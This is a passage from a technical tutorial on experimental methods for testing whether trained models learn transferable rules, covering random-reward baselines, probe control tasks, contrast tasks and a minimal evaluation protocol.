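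Leaked problems cannot explain every such gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and a partly trained OLMo-2 model that initially solved 20.5% of them. They trained it with random rewards on prompts in which random tokens replaced the question. The best of 32 runs reached 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, but no run scored above 23% without that instruction. Neither the rewards nor the questions contained any mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the necessary skill.

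*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests comparing results on individual questions as well as average scores. On a test without leaked answers, a Qwen model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. If training on A improves a model on the same puzzles in B whether A's answers are real or shuffled, the rule probably had little to do with either gain.

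### Puzzles that look alike but follow no rule

A model may fail under a new rule just because that rule is harder. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by removing the rule while keeping the statistics.

Kumar and colleagues used a game played on a seven-by-seven board of hidden tiles, in which the player tries to uncover all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. On some boards, the red tiles follow a rule, such as forming a symmetrical pattern or a rectangle. To make matching boards without the rule, they trained a network to predict a hidden tile from all the others, then started with a random board and redrew every tile 20 times according to the network's predictions. On most of these boards, the number of red tiles and how often neighbouring tiles matched were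 about the same as on the original boards.

People did better on the boards with a rule, but neural networks trained separately on each type did slightly better on the boards without one. This suggests that the networks had learned the statistics and gained nothing from the rule. The comparison is imperfect because only the networks practised and because the match was not exact for the symmetrical boards.

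The method could be adapted to finetuning. One copy of a model would train on ordinary ARC-style tasks and another on tasks with similar grids but no consistent rule, and both would take the same test. This would change the data less than shuffling labels does, because the outputs could still look like plausible answers to their inputs.

Changing a puzzle's surface features is most informative when the experimenter already suspects a particular wrong rule. Beger and colleagues describe a ConceptARC puzzle in which the answer is the middle colour in a row. Claude's stated rule was to find the digits that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer because of how the puzzle happened to number its colours. Renumbering them so that the middle colour no longer has the second-smallest of these digits would make the two rules give different answers.

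### What a probe adds

A probe may score high because the network's internal vectors encode the property it tests for, or because the probe learned the task during its own training.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. Their probes had to identify the part of speech of each word, choosing from 45 tags. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this only by memorising the words. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

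selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score equally well on the real tags, but the large one could have reached much of its score by memorising. The linear probe's score is therefore better evidence that the network's vectors distinguish parts of speech.

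The control has its own weakness, because it assumes that only the probe can supply the random tags. A network's vectors usually show which word they represent, which makes a random tag for each word easier to learn. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe reached 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, even though other tests suggested that it was the most selective probe.

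Deliège and colleagues tested their probe on new puzzles, so its perfect score on LUCD can't have come from memorising individual ones. But that score doesn't show that the network could apply the rule. When they gave Vision ARC its training tasks again as if they were new, the tuned embedding was close to the original for 91.2% of the tasks the network solved and 77.1% of those it failed. The network therefore often gave a wrong answer even when the embedding was recognisable. Deliège and colleagues add that memorising the tasks might be enough to produce such a match.

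### Testing abstraction through transfer

An, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?*, define abstraction as finding a general pattern in particular examples and using it elsewhere. If a model has learned a pattern in this sense, it should help with another task that shares the pattern and nothing else. They turn this into an experiment with three tasks:

- Task A teaches the pattern.
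- Task B has the same pattern but different surface features. Its training set is too limited to teach the pattern fully.
- Task C, the contrast task, has A's surface features but a different pattern.

They finetune three copies of the model on B. One has had no earlier training on A or C, one has trained on A, and one has trained on C. The gain from A is

Δ(A ⇒ B) = score after A and then B − score after B alone

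and they calculate the gain from C in the same way. If the model learned the pattern, A should help a great deal and C much less. If A helped only by giving the model more practice with long sentences or the answer format, C should help about as much.

In their main experiment, the pattern is a grammar. Task B translates sentences into a formal notation, turning "Emma liked that a girl saw" into LIKE (EMMA) CCOMP SEE (GIRL). The training sentences have at most two nested clauses, but some test sentences have up to 12. Task A uses the same grammar with different words. Task C uses Task A's words but reverses the order of the notation.

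| Model | B only | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, pretrained | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
| T5, random starting weights | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2, random starting weights | 5.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

The two pretrained language models gained 53 and 40 points from A and practically nothing from C. The models without pretraining gained almost nothing from A, even though they scored above 98% on new examples from it. A high score on A therefore didn't show that a model had learned anything it could use on other datasets.

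T5 came within 10% of its best score on A about 48,000 training steps before it did so on B. An experimenter who stopped training as soon as the score on A levelled off would have underestimated the transfer.

An and colleagues also looked for where T5 stores the grammar. They identified 36 of its 432 attention heads, the parts that relate words to each other, as most important for the test. Freezing these heads while the model trained on B raised its score from 92.8% to 96.6% in one version of the experiment, but freezing 36 random heads made no real difference. This goes further than a probe because it changes the network and measures the effect on its answers.

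Unlike shuffled labels, the contrast task C gives a model something it can learn as thoroughly as A, so the two copies differ in what they learned. But C can also interfere with B, because a model that has learned to write the notation backwards has to unlearn this. That may cancel out any benefit from practice with long sentences, so C's gain of about zero may understate how much of A's gain came from such practice.

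An and colleagues measure how much training on A helps a model that then trains on B, as Małkiński and Mańdziuk did with I-RAVEN-Mesh. Too much training on B can make the model forget what it learned from A, so they stopped that training early. The result also differs from the transferred share, which compares scores on B before any training on B.

The experiment with shuffled answers by Yun and colleagues came close to this design, but its Raven layouts shared most of their vocabulary, and it had no contrast task. A fuller test could use a text version of I-RAVEN for A and apply the same four rules to the pitch, length and loudness of musical notes for B. C would keep I-RAVEN's shapes and colours but replace the rules. For instance, each third picture could repeat the size of the picture above it and the colour of the picture to its left.

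### A worked example

This example uses invented scores for a model tested on dataset B without finetuning and after each of three kinds of training. The two columns show two possible outcomes, which differ only in the score after training on shuffled labels.

| Training before the test on B | First outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A | 35% | 35% |
| A with shuffled labels | 33% | 21% |
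| B | 90% | 90% |

The transferred share is (35 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 15/70, or 21%, in both cases.

In the first case, 13 of the 15 points remain when the training data lacks the rule. Perhaps the untuned model often replied in the wrong format, and either kind of training on A corrected this. Only two points, or 3% of the possible gain, depend on the right answers. Even these could be due to chance, since if B has 500 test puzzles, the difference between two scores of this size has a standard error of about three points.

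In the second outcome, only one point of the gain remains and the other 14 depend on the right answers. Those 14 points are 20% of the possible gain and about five times the standard error, so the model must have learned something from how A's puzzles relate to their answers. This could be the rule or a shortcut through the answer options that also works on B. Balancing B's options and retesting the same model would help show which it learned.

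Training on random labels might also have harmed the model enough to hide a benefit from practice. A contrast task that pairs A's pictures with different rules would help test this. If a copy trained on that task scored 22% on B, the gain would likely have come from A's own rules or a shortcut tied to them. If it scored 32%, most of the gain would have come from practice that any consistent task in this format provides, and the shuffled score would have been misleading.

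Either way, most of the possible gain did not transfer. The copy trained on B reached 90%, so B is not too hard for the model. The other four explanations for poor transfer are still possible.

### A minimal protocol

A convincing study of transfer needs at least the four scores in the example, and preferably a contrast task. All training runs should use the same number of puzzles and steps. Four further precautions make the scores easier to trust.

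The first is to repeat every run with several random seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the averages of two sets of n runs can easily differ by chance by up to

1.96 × s × √(2/n)

With the 1.94 points that Nguyen and Trinh measured, this margin is 2.4 points for five runs of each kind, and getting it below two points takes eight of each. Results vary far more between runs with some methods. In one experiment by Mao and colleagues, 16 runs with random rewards gained 4.5 points on average, while the best gained 66.5, so reporting only the best run would have been badly misleading.

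Experimenters should also test on several datasets, including one with new surface features, one with a new rule and one in which known shortcuts fail. Geirhos and colleagues recommend tests that differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution and are hard for most current models. The last criterion helps find weaknesses, but choosing datasets because models fail on them will make transfer look rarer than it is. Experimenters should finetune more than one starting model too, because a result from a Qwen model may not hold for a Llama model, as *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found with random rewards.

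Datasets need to be checked for overlap because one may contain an altered copy of a puzzle in another. Nguyen and Trinh compared their tasks with 19,721 others and counted two as the same if they differed only by rotation, reflection or a change of colours. This check still misses puzzles that share a rule but have different grids, so it is better to hold out whole rules than random puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh held out 600 rules with all their tasks.

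Finally, A and B should be about equally hard. Researchers can check this by comparing how well copies of the model trained on each dataset do on new puzzles from that dataset. They can also compare scores with those of a simple program. Kumar and colleagues used one that clicked at random next to red tiles it had already found, and ran it 1,000 times on each board to tell whether a low score came from poor play or an unlucky board. People's accuracy on the two datasets is a less reliable measure, because a change that makes no difference to people, such as a shuffled alphabet, can make a puzzle much harder for a model.
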